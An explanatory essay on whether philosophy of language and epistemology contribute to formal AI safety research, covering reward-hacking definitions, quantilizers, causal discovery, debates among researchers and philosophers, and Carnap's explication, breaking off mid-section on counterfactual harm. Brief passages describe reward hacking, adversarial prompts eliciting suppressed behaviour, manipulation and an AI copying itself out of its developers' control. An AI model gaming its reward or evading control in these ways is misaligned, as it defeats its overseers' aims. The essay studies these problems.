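# Do philosophy of language and epistemology contribute to formal AI safety research?

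## What is formal safety research, and which parts of philosophy are in question?

AI safety research aims to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing harm through malfunction, misuse or the pursuit of unintended goals. Much of it is experimental. Researchers train a model, put it in some situation and record what it does. Formal safety research is the part that produces definitions, theorems, algorithms with proved properties, or precisely defined measurements. Philosophers of language have long asked what makes a word or a rule mean one thing rather than another, and epistemologists have asked what anyone may conclude from limited evidence. Safety researchers run into questions that sound very similar, but people disagree about whether the similarity has ever led to anything a mathematician or an engineer could use.

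A good deal of formal work concerns alignment, which usually means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, though the word has other meanings. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, separate three ideals: that a system reliably does the tasks people give it, that its use does not create or worsen undesirable social trends, and that a very capable system does not end up optimizing for outcomes that leave people without control. They trace the phrase "AI alignment" to work from around 2016 on the last of these, the takeover problem. Progress on one ideal can set back another. For example, a model that makes fewer factual errors is better at its tasks, but someone worried about takeover may object to its being more competent unless specific countermeasures come with the improvement.

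### Training, reward and priors

Programmers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Training is a procedure that changes a very large number of adjustable numbers in a program until the program's outputs score well. In reinforcement learning, the score is a number called the reward, which the system receives for what it does in an environment. A policy is a rule that assigns to each situation an action, or a probability for each possible action. The value of a policy is the total reward expected from following it, usually with later rewards counting for less.

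A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey written to recruit mathematicians, gives the invented example of a tool for proving inequalities. Its specification is roughly that, given some hypotheses and an inequality, the tool must output a proof that a computer can check or say "unknown". The developers score the tool by the fraction of benchmark statements it proves within a fixed time and length, train it on many worked proofs, test it on inequalities they held back, and release it. They then receive complaints. The tool has produced a correct proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician had in mind, which the specification allowed. It also breaks down on cases such as a zero denominator, because the training proofs rarely contained any. The test gave no warning because the held-back problems reused the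 same forms and substitutions as the training problems. The trouble with zero denominators is a failure of out-of-distribution generalization, which is how a trained system behaves on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

Probability theory offers a way to think about why training settles on one behaviour when several would have fitted the examples. A prior is the probability a reasoner assigns to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. Under Bayes's theorem, the reasoner multiplies each prior by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a cleaning robot has earned full reward in every training run. Its policy might be to clean rooms, or to make rooms look clean to the scoring camera. If both hypotheses predict the same record, both priors are multiplied by the same number, so odds of nine to one before the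 first run are still nine to one after the thousandth. Philosophers call this underdetermination. The evidence fits incompatible hypotheses equally well, and only the prior, or evidence of a different kind, can separate them. A neural network has no explicit prior, but training still reaches some solutions more readily than others. Levine's list of open mathematical questions includes which algorithm training will select from the many that fit the data.

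### What the formal work looks like

Reward hacking supplies a good example of a definition. The term covers cases where a system scores well on an imperfect stand-in for what people want (a proxy) and badly on the thing itself, as when a boat in a racing game circles to collect bonus items and never follows the course. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, illustrate their definition with a household robot. Its owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each, but writes a reward that mentions only the attic. By the written reward, cleaning the attic beats cleaning the other two rooms, 1 to 0. By the owner's true reward it loses, 1 to 2. In general, two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

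J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the values of a policy under each reward. If the owner mentions the attic and the bedroom and forgets only the kitchen, no such pair of cleaning plans exists. The written reward is incomplete, but it never puts a worse plan strictly above a better one.

That result depends on the robot having only eight possible plans, and it no longer holds if the robot can act with probabilities. Cleaning the attic half the time, and nothing else, earns 0.5 under both the written reward and the true one. Always cleaning the kitchen earns 0 under the written reward and 1 under the true one, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the normal situation. On any set of policies rich enough to contain small variations in every direction, an unhackable pair of rewards must rank all policies identically,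 unless one of the rewards gives every policy the same value. This is because value is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state, and when two linear scores rank policies differently, some small change in behaviour will raise one and lower the other.

Other researchers have since worked on the definition and the proofs. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects the definition as too restrictive and calls for one that separates reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to a companion theorem about finite sets of policies, and extends the idea from rewards to world models, the simulations of its surroundings that an agent uses to plan. It shows that if two world models disagree at all about which policies in a large set are better, they will almost always rank some pair in opposite orders. Dalrymple,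 in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a document setting out a funding area for the British research agency ARIA, suggests that combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs may be the way to make AI safe. The reversal theorem does not refute that plan, and the same paper derives a planning horizon within which the damage stays bounded, but the theorem does make the accuracy of the model a safety question in its own right.

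The quantilizer is an example of an algorithm with a proved property. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, describes the idea, which is Jessica Taylor's. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It ranks the actions by the system's goal and picks at random from the top 10 per cent, whereas a maximizer would pick the single best. The proof is short. This restriction makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was, so the expected damage is at most ten times that of the ordinary behaviour. If a human doing the job causes $100 of damage on average, the quantilizer causes at most $1,000 on average, even when the damage is of a kind that nobody thought to write down. The guarantee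 is modest, because any flaws in the starting distribution carry over to the quantilizer. Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

Measurements can be formal too. Developers often tune a language model by rewarding good answers and penalizing departures from the original model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives an exact expression for the largest increase in average reward possible under a given penalty. The increase equals the penalty's weight times the Jeffreys divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the original model and the ideally tuned one. This quantity can also be written as a covariance under the original model alone, so a developer can estimate it before tuning by sampling and scoring that model's answers. The estimate covers only the reward as scored, and the paper also shows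 how a faulty reward combined with a weak penalty leads to reward hacking.

Many results in this area are negative. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about large language models, describes the search for hard limits as one main line of work. One of its examples is a 2024 result by Wolf and colleagues, which implies that methods that weaken a model's bad behaviour without removing it cannot guarantee safety against prompts an attacker has crafted to bring that behaviour out.

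### Language and knowledge

Levine writes that the early stages of building a system, where someone must define the desired behaviour and decide how to measure it, rely on philosophers and economists as well as mathematicians. *Bridging Minds and Machines* (2025) lists metaphysics, epistemology, logic and ethics as representative topics of philosophy. The list does not include philosophy of language, though philosophers generally treat it as a major field. Epistemology studies what knowledge is, how far it extends and how people acquire it. Formal epistemology, a modern branch, pursues those questions with probability theory and logic. Philosophy of language studies how words get their meanings, how they refer to things, and how speakers convey something other than what their words literally mean.

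David Hume is one of three historical figures who come up repeatedly. He argued in the eighteenth century that no amount of past experience can prove anything about the next case. Replying that the future has always resembled the past assumes what is in dispute. Safety researchers have reason to care about this argument because a safety test is a record of past cases.

Immanuel Kant held in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that the mind organizes what the senses deliver, placing it in space and time and applying concepts such as cause, and that without this organization we could not experience objects. For machine learning, this suggests that a learner may need structure it did not get from its data.

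In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to add two and does it faultlessly up to 1000, then continues 1004, 1008, 1012. The pupil's earlier answers fit the teacher's rule, but they also fit a rule that switches to adding four after 1000. The rule-following problem is to explain what makes the teacher's continuation the correct one. People often mention it together with Hume's problem, but the two differ. Hume's problem, applied to the inequality prover, is whether its outputs will stay correct, given that we know what a correct output would be. The rule-following problem is what settled which outputs would count as correct for inputs nobody had considered.

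Ethics asks what is good or right, and decision theory asks which choice is rational given what one believes and wants. Both have closer and more obvious ties to AI safety than philosophy of language and epistemology do, and a verdict on philosophy as a whole would depend heavily on them. Most of the headings in *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to*, a list by the cryptographer Wei Dai, fall under decision theory, ethics, metaethics (the study of what moral claims are) and the nature of philosophy itself. None of them is about language or knowledge. One reader proposed adding a question from epistemology about which "hinge propositions" (beliefs that inquiry has to take for granted) an agent should adopt.

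One item on Dai's list, open-source game theory, shows how much the boundary matters. It studies programs that can read each other's code before they act. Levine recounts a theorem about a program called FairBot, which cooperates in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although each waits for a proof about the other. Ordinary arithmetic can verify that if a proof of their mutual cooperation exists, both will find it and cooperate. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb says that whenever arithmetic proves that a statement is true if it is provable, it also proves the statement itself, so the proof the FairBots need exists. This result is formal safety research, and it comes from mathematical logic and game theory. Ethics and decision theory are therefore useful here only as comparisons.

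### Four different claims

People who say that philosophy matters to this work may be saying any of the following.

1. (Descent) The formal work grew historically out of philosophical work.
2. (Limits) Philosophers' arguments expose what a formal method cannot do.
3. (Definitions) Philosophers' analyses supply the exact concepts that the formal work uses. Rudolf Carnap's name for replacing a vague concept with an exact one that serves a stated purpose was explication.
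4. (Skill) People trained in philosophy do this kind of work well.

These claims are easy to confuse. *Alternative AI Philosophy* (2026), a paper on Daoism and education, opens with a 1995 remark by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, that "AI needs many ideas that have hitherto been studied only by philosophers". It then reports that the major AI laboratories increasingly hire philosophers. But McCarthy was talking about ideas, and hiring philosophers is weak evidence even that their skills are useful in formal research, since a laboratory may hire them for work that has nothing to do with theorems.

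Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) make a more careful case in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, but it runs into the same difficulty. They write about the attempt to explain trained networks by finding the mechanisms inside them. They report that philosophers found faults in methods for reading a model's beliefs off its internal states (limits), recommend philosophical accounts of lying and deception (definitions), and hold that researchers need philosophical training to handle such questions effectively (skill). They then answer an imagined sceptic who demands proof that philosophy can bring progress. Part of their answer is that prominent technical papers on causation cite philosophers, including Hume. Citations are rather weak evidence of descent, because an author can cite Hume without using anything he said. The rest of the answer is a case study of research on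 whether language models can introspect. This is stronger evidence, because the philosophers' distinctions changed the design of the experiments.

Reward hacking shows that the claim of descent can hold without support for the other claims. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought about machines that might threaten human survival. A technical agenda called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned their concerns into five research problems, including reward hacking. If this history is right, the claim of descent holds. But the definition that Skalse and colleagues gave compares the expected rewards of two policies, and every term in it comes from reinforcement learning. A theorem exposed the limit, and its proof uses linear algebra and analysis but no philosopher's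 argument. The case doesn't support the claim of skill either, since the proof requires no training in philosophy and Yudkowsky is self-taught. The ancestry is also mixed, because Skalse and colleagues connect their subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that optimizing a proxy measure tends to backfire, and Charles Goodhart was an economist.

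## Why do some researchers say philosophy has little to offer, and what do others answer?

A sceptic about philosophy would expect most cases to resemble reward hacking, where philosophers raised a worry and other people did the formal work. Luke Muehlhauser has given some of the bluntest reasons for this view. In 2012, while running the institute now called MIRI, he wrote a series of posts on academic philosophy for LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI safety. He had published a post titled *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline* in 2011.

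### Philosophy's record

Muehlhauser complains that philosophers spend too much time debating definitions and reinterpreting old authors, and too little learning the relevant science. He also says they judge theories by intuition without much curiosity about how brains produce intuitions. He concludes that people who work this way will seldom discover anything true. In *A reply to Mark Linsenmayer about philosophy*, he guesses that 99 per cent of philosophy is worthless, compared with 88 per cent of physics.

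He does cite one measurement, in *Philosophy Needs to Trust Your Rationality Even Though It Shouldn't* (2012). The Cognitive Reflection Test has three questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. One asks what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people want to say ten cents, but the answer is five. In an internet survey, people with graduate training in philosophy averaged 1.32 out of 3. The average was 1.53 for people sitting by a river to watch fireworks, 1.63 for Princeton undergraduates, 2.18 for MIT students, and 2.69 for a LessWrong meetup group. These groups took the test under different conditions, and the people at the meetup may well have seen the questions before. The scores are still some evidence against the claim of skill, but they don't show whether a philosopher's definition is useful to somebody else.

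Muehlhauser criticizes less of philosophy than his titles suggest. He defended mainstream philosophy in an argument with Yudkowsky, and called it a trivial point that the field produces some useful things. In 2012 he proposed that philosophy students begin with Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for the mathematics of causation, and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors of judgment, and leave Plato and Kant for later. He wanted more formal epistemology and linguistics, and less epistemology and philosophy of language from before 1980. Carnegie Mellon University already taught philosophy in roughly this way, and he advised going further. He could therefore accept that formal epistemology helps safety research while expecting nothing from Kant or Wittgenstein.

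Jonathan Livengood, a philosopher whose survey had produced the figure of 1.32, replied at length. He said his graduate courses had assigned more Kahneman than Plato or Kant, and guessed that 20 to 25 per cent of the teaching at leading departments was similar. Muehlhauser answered that this training was unusual, though neither of them had data. Livengood also saw no reason why old philosophy should age worse than old physics or statistics. He recommended Carnap and found Wittgenstein's later work enormously useful for preventing unnecessary disputes about words.

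Livengood's reply supports the sceptics on one point. His teachers had told him that conceptual analysis, the attempt to state exactly what something like knowledge consists of, does not work, except possibly in the logician Alfred Tarski's account of logical consequence. If they were right, safety researchers should not expect to find finished definitions in philosophy journals. Explication might still work, since it can depart from ordinary usage where that helps.

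Other philosophers make much larger claims for their field. Horgan's *Scientific American* blog post *Philosophers Push Back* printed replies from several of them, and the achievements they claimed included the invention of science. This claim is hard to assess because people tend to stop calling a subject philosophy once it has reliable methods. Physics, for example, was called "natural philosophy" in Newton's day. Leaving out every subject that became a separate field understates what philosophy achieved, but crediting it with all of science doesn't help us judge what philosophers can do now. It's more useful to look for recent work that philosophers did as philosophers and that engineers went on to use.

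### An algorithm from a philosophy department

Causal discovery is probably the best example, and it comes from Carnegie Mellon's philosophy department, which Muehlhauser admires. He reports that Clark Glymour, a philosopher there, suggested that universities short of money could stop funding philosophy departments whose work scientists and engineers don't cite. Glymour's own work easily passes this test. He, Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines wrote *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993), which sets out conditions under which a computer can infer causes from data without an experiment.

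Suppose a car rental firm checks every car each morning and records whether the battery is flat, whether the tank is empty and whether the car starts. Across all the cars, knowing about the battery tells you nothing about the tank. Among the cars that won't start, it does, because if the tank turns out to be full then a flat battery becomes more likely. When two things are unrelated overall but become related once you fix a third, the natural explanation is that both of them cause the third:

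battery → starting ← tank.

Other patterns settle less. Suppose A and C are correlated, but the correlation disappears among cases that have the same value of B. Three arrangements predict exactly this:

A → B → C, A ← B ← C, and A ← B → C.

More data of the same kind will never distinguish them, so this is a precise case of underdetermination. The algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables, then deletes a link whenever the two variables are independent given some set of the others. It uses patterns like the one with the cars to decide which way some of the remaining links point, and leaves the rest without a direction.

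With enough data, the answer is correct if three assumptions hold. The first is that once you know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can give you more information about it. The second is that no two influences cancel each other exactly. The third is that no unrecorded factor is a common cause of two recorded ones. The third assumption often fails in practice, and the authors developed other methods for that case.

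Here people employed as philosophers took up the old philosophical question of when we can infer a cause from a correlation, and produced definitions, theorems and a program. This refutes the general claim that philosophers can't produce such work, although the work isn't AI safety research and required a good deal of statistics and computer science.

### Mistakes that nobody catches

The low scores and bad reading lists would matter less if philosophers could tell when they had gone wrong. In *Philosophy Needs to Trust Your Rationality Even Though It Shouldn't*, Muehlhauser notes that philosophers and mathematicians almost always agree about whether an argument is valid in a given formal system. But while mathematicians start from axioms and theorems with strong proofs, philosophers start from substantive claims about the world, which may be supported by little more than their intuitions.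 A false premise can then last for a very long time because no failed experiment or broken program exposes it.

Much the same worry came up in 2022, when Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, explained why he was optimistic about the company's approach, which relied on AI systems to help with alignment research. In the discussion that followed, someone who appears to be Leike (the next commenter asks how he can justify his optimism) wrote that he was less hopeful about AI help with philosophy than with technical research. He said that philosophy is often much harder to evaluate, and that checking it may not even be easier than producing it. He could easily picture an AI writing a persuasive manifesto that is very difficult to refute. It is harder to do that with a false claim about an algorithm.

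The person who replied accepted all this and was alarmed by it. If training AI systems to do philosophy fails, people might discover the failure only when the systems match or exceed humans at everything else. Worse, the training might seem to succeed because people find the wrong arguments convincing. The two commenters agree about feedback but draw nearly opposite lessons from it. Formal research partly shares this problem, which is one reason to favour the second commenter's lesson. Anyone competent can check Skalse and colleagues' proof, but no proof can show that their definition captures what people mean by reward hacking. Still, the theorem provided some feedback, since a definition of "unhackable" that excludes nearly every pair of rewards needs another look. The same problem in an informal analysis might have gone unnoticed for years.

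### What philosophy adds to technical skill

Another objection is that even projects that look philosophical rely on other skills instead. luciaquirke, who works on tools for interpreting neural networks, comes close to this view in *I think you're privileging the hypothesis that AI safety is philosophy-loaded*. It was a reply to an essay that urged people at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to take "technical philosophy" more seriously.

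Skeptics suspect that a philosophical question can be hard to answer even if it corresponds to nothing equally difficult in reality. luciaquirke thinks that strictly philosophical questions are nearly always unanswerable, often because they are badly posed, even when the matter they seem to be about is easy to deal with in practice. For example, a weather forecaster can check whether it rains on 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain without settling what probability is.

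luciaquirke then says that philosophy becomes relevant to alignment only when it comes with so much practical knowledge of machine learning that most people would no longer call it philosophy. The example is Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic who works on how Claude behaves. Her work could equally go under the name of choosing a good character for Claude, and somebody could do it with common sense and good taste, though luciaquirke allows that they might do it worse. This is a significant concession. If the philosopher does the job better, then her training may be contributing something, whatever we call the job.

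luciaquirke would reconsider if successful researchers used philosophical reasoning to produce important machine learning results, such as a more efficient way to build networks in which most of the connections are zero. The reasoning would have to be in the style of Yudkowsky or Nate Soares, another writer from MIRI, though luciaquirke admits to having no definition of that style. So luciaquirke mainly doubts one school of thought about AI. This test also excludes much of formal safety research, such as a proof that some safety method can't work, which would be valuable even if it never made a network more efficient.

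A mathematical version of the objection would be that the result depends only on the theorem, so crediting a philosopher adds nothing. This is roughly right for reward hacking. As a general rule, though, it would dismiss everyone's contribution, because any name can be removed from a finished theorem without affecting the proof. Any contribution from philosophy would have come earlier, in deciding what to define. In causal discovery the objection fails for a simpler reason, which is that philosophers proved theorems themselves.

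### Wei Dai's list and the shortage of time

Wei Dai thinks that AI safety needs far more philosophy than it gets. He suspected that philosophers stayed away partly because they didn't know the problems existed, so he published *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to* in 2019. One researcher agreed that philosophers could make important contributions, but listed almost entirely different problems. These included what it means for a system to have goals, and the assumptions behind proposals for supervising AI by breaking hard questions into easier ones, in particular the role language plays in those proposals. The researcher thought Daniel Dennett's work on the "intentional stance", which treats a system as if it had beliefs and desires in order to predict it, was a good place to start.

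Dai didn't see what work was left to do on defining a rational agent. Economists already define one by a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected number. The other researcher thought that such definitions explained very little, and that philosophers were the best people to work out what it means to treat something as a rational agent. A third reader warned that questions such as the nature of philosophy had already received all the answers they would get, and that people sent to work on them would be frustrated.

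In October 2025 Dai reported that a few philosophers had called the list helpful or said they might work on some of the problems, but that he knew of no concrete follow-ups. He compared alignment teams without professional philosophers to people trying to build a particle collider with engineers but no physicists. In the same discussion, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that perhaps 50 philosophers engage with AI safety or with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. He thought the rest were unlikely to change their life's work. He also saw few signs that people in AI wanted philosophical work or would use it. He was spending about half of his own research time analysing how AI systems improve with scale, where he found progress much easier to demonstrate.

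The lack of follow-ups is a poor result for Dai's list, but it is weak evidence about philosophy of language or epistemology, because the list barely covers them.

In 2014 Nick Bostrom described the situation as "philosophy with a deadline", a phrase quoted in Semafor's *AI revolution boosts work for philosophers*. For some people the deadline is a reason to work on other things. One philosopher who had moved into AI safety full-time told Dai that his questions were as important as Dai thought, but intractable. In this philosopher's view, answering each one would require reading at least ten papers, probably many more, and probably writing a book. The author would probably not be confident in the answer, and other philosophers would not accept it anyway. Derek Parfit spent decades on *On What Matters*, trying to settle the main questions of ethics, and persuaded very few of his colleagues.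 To the philosopher, it seemed better to build AI assistants with no philosophical agenda of their own, then ask them to map every position with its objections and replies.

Dai answered that such a map grows exponentially, that nobody knows how much of it a given problem requires, and that philosophers who have read the same literature still come to different conclusions. Another participant thought the difficulty was a reason to slow AI development. Dai conceded that many of his problems were probably not the best use of one person's time, and said that for now he would like philosophers to make the problems clear to AI researchers and the people in charge.

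The argument from time is fairly convincing about ethics, where Parfit's example comes from. It's weaker for smaller tasks, such as showing that a method for reading a model's beliefs rests on a mistake. Philosophers can do that without agreeing on what matters in life, and Williams and colleagues report that philosophers have already found faults of that sort.

### Joe Carlsmith's middle position

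Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character, wrote an essay on this question in 2026, speaking only for himself. He accepts some versions of the idea that alignment needs philosophy and rejects others.

The version he accepts starts from how philosophers propose an analysis of a concept and then test it on strange cases. For instance, they might analyze knowledge as a true belief that someone has good reason to hold. A person who glances at a stopped clock at the moment it happens to be right has a true belief about the time and a good reason for it, but most philosophers would say that she doesn't know the time. They call this a Gettier case, and they have to revise either the analysis or their verdict in response. Carlsmith points out that this closely resembles out-of-distribution generalization. The familiar uses of a concept are like training data,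 and the strange case is like an input from outside it.

AI systems will have to extend human concepts to many new situations. Carlsmith suspects that some of these situations have no objectively correct answer, only answers that people would or wouldn't endorse. The systems therefore need both the ability and the disposition to do philosophy in a human-like way. He expects the disposition to be harder to achieve, because a very capable system will know how humans would extend their concepts but might still extend them differently. His main example is manipulation. An advanced AI could influence people in ways they can't follow, and it would have to judge which of these count as manipulation. If it judged wrongly, the people affected would have trouble noticing.

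Carlsmith rejects the idea that we must build an AI with exactly the right values, so trustworthy that it could safely run everything. Yudkowsky argued that we couldn't build even a paperclip-making machine that worked as intended, because extreme optimization would drive it towards borderline paperclips, which it would classify differently from us. Carlsmith replies that a concept has to withstand only as much optimization as the system applies to it. A system that keeps its conduct honest, without trying to be as honest as possible, puts less strain on the concept of honesty.

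He also doesn't think that anyone has to solve consciousness or ethics before building advanced AI. The worst things an AI might do, such as killing everyone or copying itself out of its developers' control, are easy to recognize as unacceptable. One reader found the combination confusing, because a world where we have to worry about superhuman manipulation already seemed absurdly dangerous.

Carlsmith makes a good case that extending concepts to new cases is a real safety problem. But he wants AI systems that reason well about such cases, and he expects researchers to achieve this with much the same methods they would use to get other hard-to-check research out of AI. That is different from claiming that a theory from the philosophy of language will supply a definition or an algorithm, so someone could accept the whole essay and still think that Wittgenstein has nothing to offer an engineer.

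### Philosophers at AI companies

Dai's complaint about missing philosophers is now somewhat out of date. *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026), on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, lists Askell, Carlsmith, Ben Levinstein and Jackson Kernion at Anthropic, and five people at Google DeepMind. In July 2026 the site added Harvey Lederman, who was joining Anthropic to work on "alignment and character". *Czy AI może mieć moralność?*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita relaying a *New York Times* report, puts the number of philosophers at six or more at each company. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said of philosophers that the company had "just hired a whole bunch of them", according to the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026).

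Most of these philosophers' known work is not formal. Observer's *The Philosophers Shaping Today's Most Powerful A.I. at Top Firms* (2026) describes Askell and Carlsmith working on Claude's character, and Iason Gabriel, whose background is in political philosophy, leading DeepMind's work on AI and morality. DeepMind also hired Henry Shevlin to study machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and readiness for more general systems. Rzeczpospolita reports that Geoff Keeling ran workshops there on "moral imagination" to help engineers consider the ethics of their products. Levinstein and Lederman are closer to formal safety research because both have published in formal epistemology, but their appointments alone don't show that their work has produced safety results.

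People disagree about the companies' motives for hiring philosophers. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, told Observer that they were hiring people who "probe the issues", and not just people suited to public relations. Shevlin was once his doctoral student, so Godfrey-Smith isn't a neutral judge. A reader of Daily Nous worried that the hiring might be a way to make the public more comfortable with the companies' products. According to the University of Dundee (2026), the philosopher Oisín Keohane told the *Irish Times* that "anyone selling philosophy as a guarantee is overselling it". His example of philosophy having some effect was Anthropic's refusal to let the US government use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic kept to its written values under political pressure in that case, but the example didn't involve any theorems.

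Even if the motives are good, the hiring mainly supports a version of the claim of skill, that companies find some philosophers useful for some work. Samuel Elgin, a philosopher who consults for AI firms, told Daily Nous that he gives a program a dilemma, usually a moral one, challenges the weak points in its answer, and writes a report on how well it reasoned. He says the programming is completely beyond him. Another reader, about to finish a doctorate in AI ethics and governance, found that most of the jobs AI firms offered required hands-on programming.

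Cycorp, an older employer, came closer to using philosophers for formal work. It spent decades building a giant database of common sense in a logical language that a computer could reason with, and it hired philosophers as "ontological engineers" to translate everyday knowledge into that language. Tim O'Keefe, a specialist in ancient philosophy who worked there for a year, recalls that the company cared most about his ability to put statements and chains of reasoning into predicate logic, which he had learned by teaching it.

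## What would count as a contribution from philosophy?

Cycorp's philosophers did formal work, but that alone doesn't show that philosophy contributed to it. The predicate logic O'Keefe brought to the job belongs to mathematics and computer science as much as to philosophy, and he could have learned it in another department. There is no agreed way to decide such cases. The four tests below are provisional, and a reasonable reader could reject any of them.

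1. (Product) The idea left behind a definition, a theorem, an algorithm or a measurement.
2. (Difference) Researchers would probably not have reached that product as soon without the idea.
3. (Safety) The product bears on a safety problem.
4. (Risk) The contribution could have turned out wrong.

Requiring a product excludes influence that nobody can trace. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) is a borderline case, which qualifies because it offers a definition, though not yet a measurement. The paper uses philosophers' accounts of scientific explanation to define when an explanation of a neural network is faithful to it. Predicting the network's outputs isn't enough, because two different procedures can give the same answers. Under the paper's definition, the explanation's intermediate steps must also closely match the numbers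 the network computes at each layer. That distinction is useful, but the definition as stated doesn't specify how to measure the match, so two researchers who chose different measures could disagree about which explanation is more faithful.

The difference test is needed because some citations, such as those to Hume in papers on causation, may be decorative. It is the hardest test to apply, since nobody can observe how the research would have gone without the philosopher. The evidence is usually indirect, such as what the researchers say they were reading, or whether people who had never encountered the idea reached the same result. A historian might also object that the test is unfair to ideas that others would soon have had anyway. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, so perhaps neither hastened it by much, but it would be odd to conclude that neither contributed.

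Causal discovery fails the safety test, and so would much good mathematics. For example, a theorem about filter-equivariant functions, a class of functions on lists, needs a further argument to connect it to safety. One objection to the test is that basic research takes a long time to become useful. In 1993 few people would have listed causal models under AI safety, but researchers now use them to define harm.

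A contribution must also risk failure, because an idea that fits whatever happens can't have guided anyone. A definition can prove useless or give absurd results in cases that everyone agrees about, even though a mathematician may object that definitions are neither right nor wrong and that a proved theorem can't turn out wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalize. This could be false, but until someone says what "understand" means here, its defenders can always answer that nobody has looked hard enough.

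### Carnap's explication

Carnap gave his fullest account of explication in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He thought it made little sense to ask whether the replacement for a vague concept was correct, because the old concept was too vague to determine an answer. One could ask only whether the replacement was satisfactory, and he gave four criteria for this. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses. It should be exact, with explicit rules for applying it. It should be fruitful, supporting many general laws or theorems. And it should be as simple as the other three criteria allow.

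His example was "fish", a word people once used for whales as well. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes whales. It was less similar to the old concept, but it let them say far more about the animals it still covered. Skalse and colleagues' definition of an unhackable reward does well on exactness and simplicity, and it supports a theorem. *Correlated Proxies* objects that the definition doesn't distinguish a reasonable proxy from a reward unrelated to the goal. This is roughly the complaint that the definition is too far from what people wanted the concept for.

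Someone writing a safety specification should be much more reluctant than a scientist to sacrifice similarity for the other criteria. A zoologist loses little by defining "fish" to exclude whales, because nobody was relying on the word to protect whales. But if a definition of "harm" leaves out an awkward kind of injury, a system that provably avoids "harm" can still inflict that injury.

### Clearing up a confusion

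In 2018 Nate Soares, then running MIRI, described much of the institute's research as "deconfusion", by which he meant making it possible to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. In his example, a ten-year-old, or a good mathematician in 1700, might wonder how infinity plus eight can still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. People who learn the modern concepts stop being puzzled by this.

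Explication begins with a concept people already use and a purpose for a sharper one, whereas deconfusion can begin before anyone knows which concept is missing. Still, the infinity example easily passes the product test. Georg Cantor defined two collections as equal in size when their members can pair off with none left over. By that definition there are as many even numbers as whole numbers (pair each *n* with 2*n*), but he proved that no such pairing exists between the whole numbers and the points on a line. MIRI's own work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved, also produced an algorithm.

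It's harder to judge whether clearing up a confusion is a contribution when no theorem follows. Feeling less confused is poor evidence of progress, because people also feel that way when they adopt a bad theory. A workable rule is to count the clarification if it leads researchers to change or drop something they produce. Suppose a philosopher shows that a test for a model's beliefs measures something else, and engineers redesign the test or drop it. She has contributed even if she proved nothing. She hasn't yet contributed if everyone finds her argument illuminating but works as before. Readers who value understanding for its own sake will find this rule too strict.

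### Two definitions of harm

Formal definitions of harm are a good test case because each step is documented. But they draw on ethics and the metaphysics of causation, so they can't show whether philosophy of language or epistemology contributes.

The account of harm that philosophers discuss most, the counterfactual comparative account, holds that an action harms someone if she would have been better off had it not happened. The philosopher Ben Bradley raised two objections to it. In one, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack, and the account implies that the heart attack didn't harm him. In the other, Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the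 account implies that Batman harmed him. Bradley concluded that harm was a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved concepts.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the account into a formula. They use causal models, which are sets of equations that say how each variable depends on others, so that one can calculate what would have happened if some action had been different. They pick a default action, such as giving no treatment, and ask how much better off the person would have been under it:

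harm = the average of max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility).

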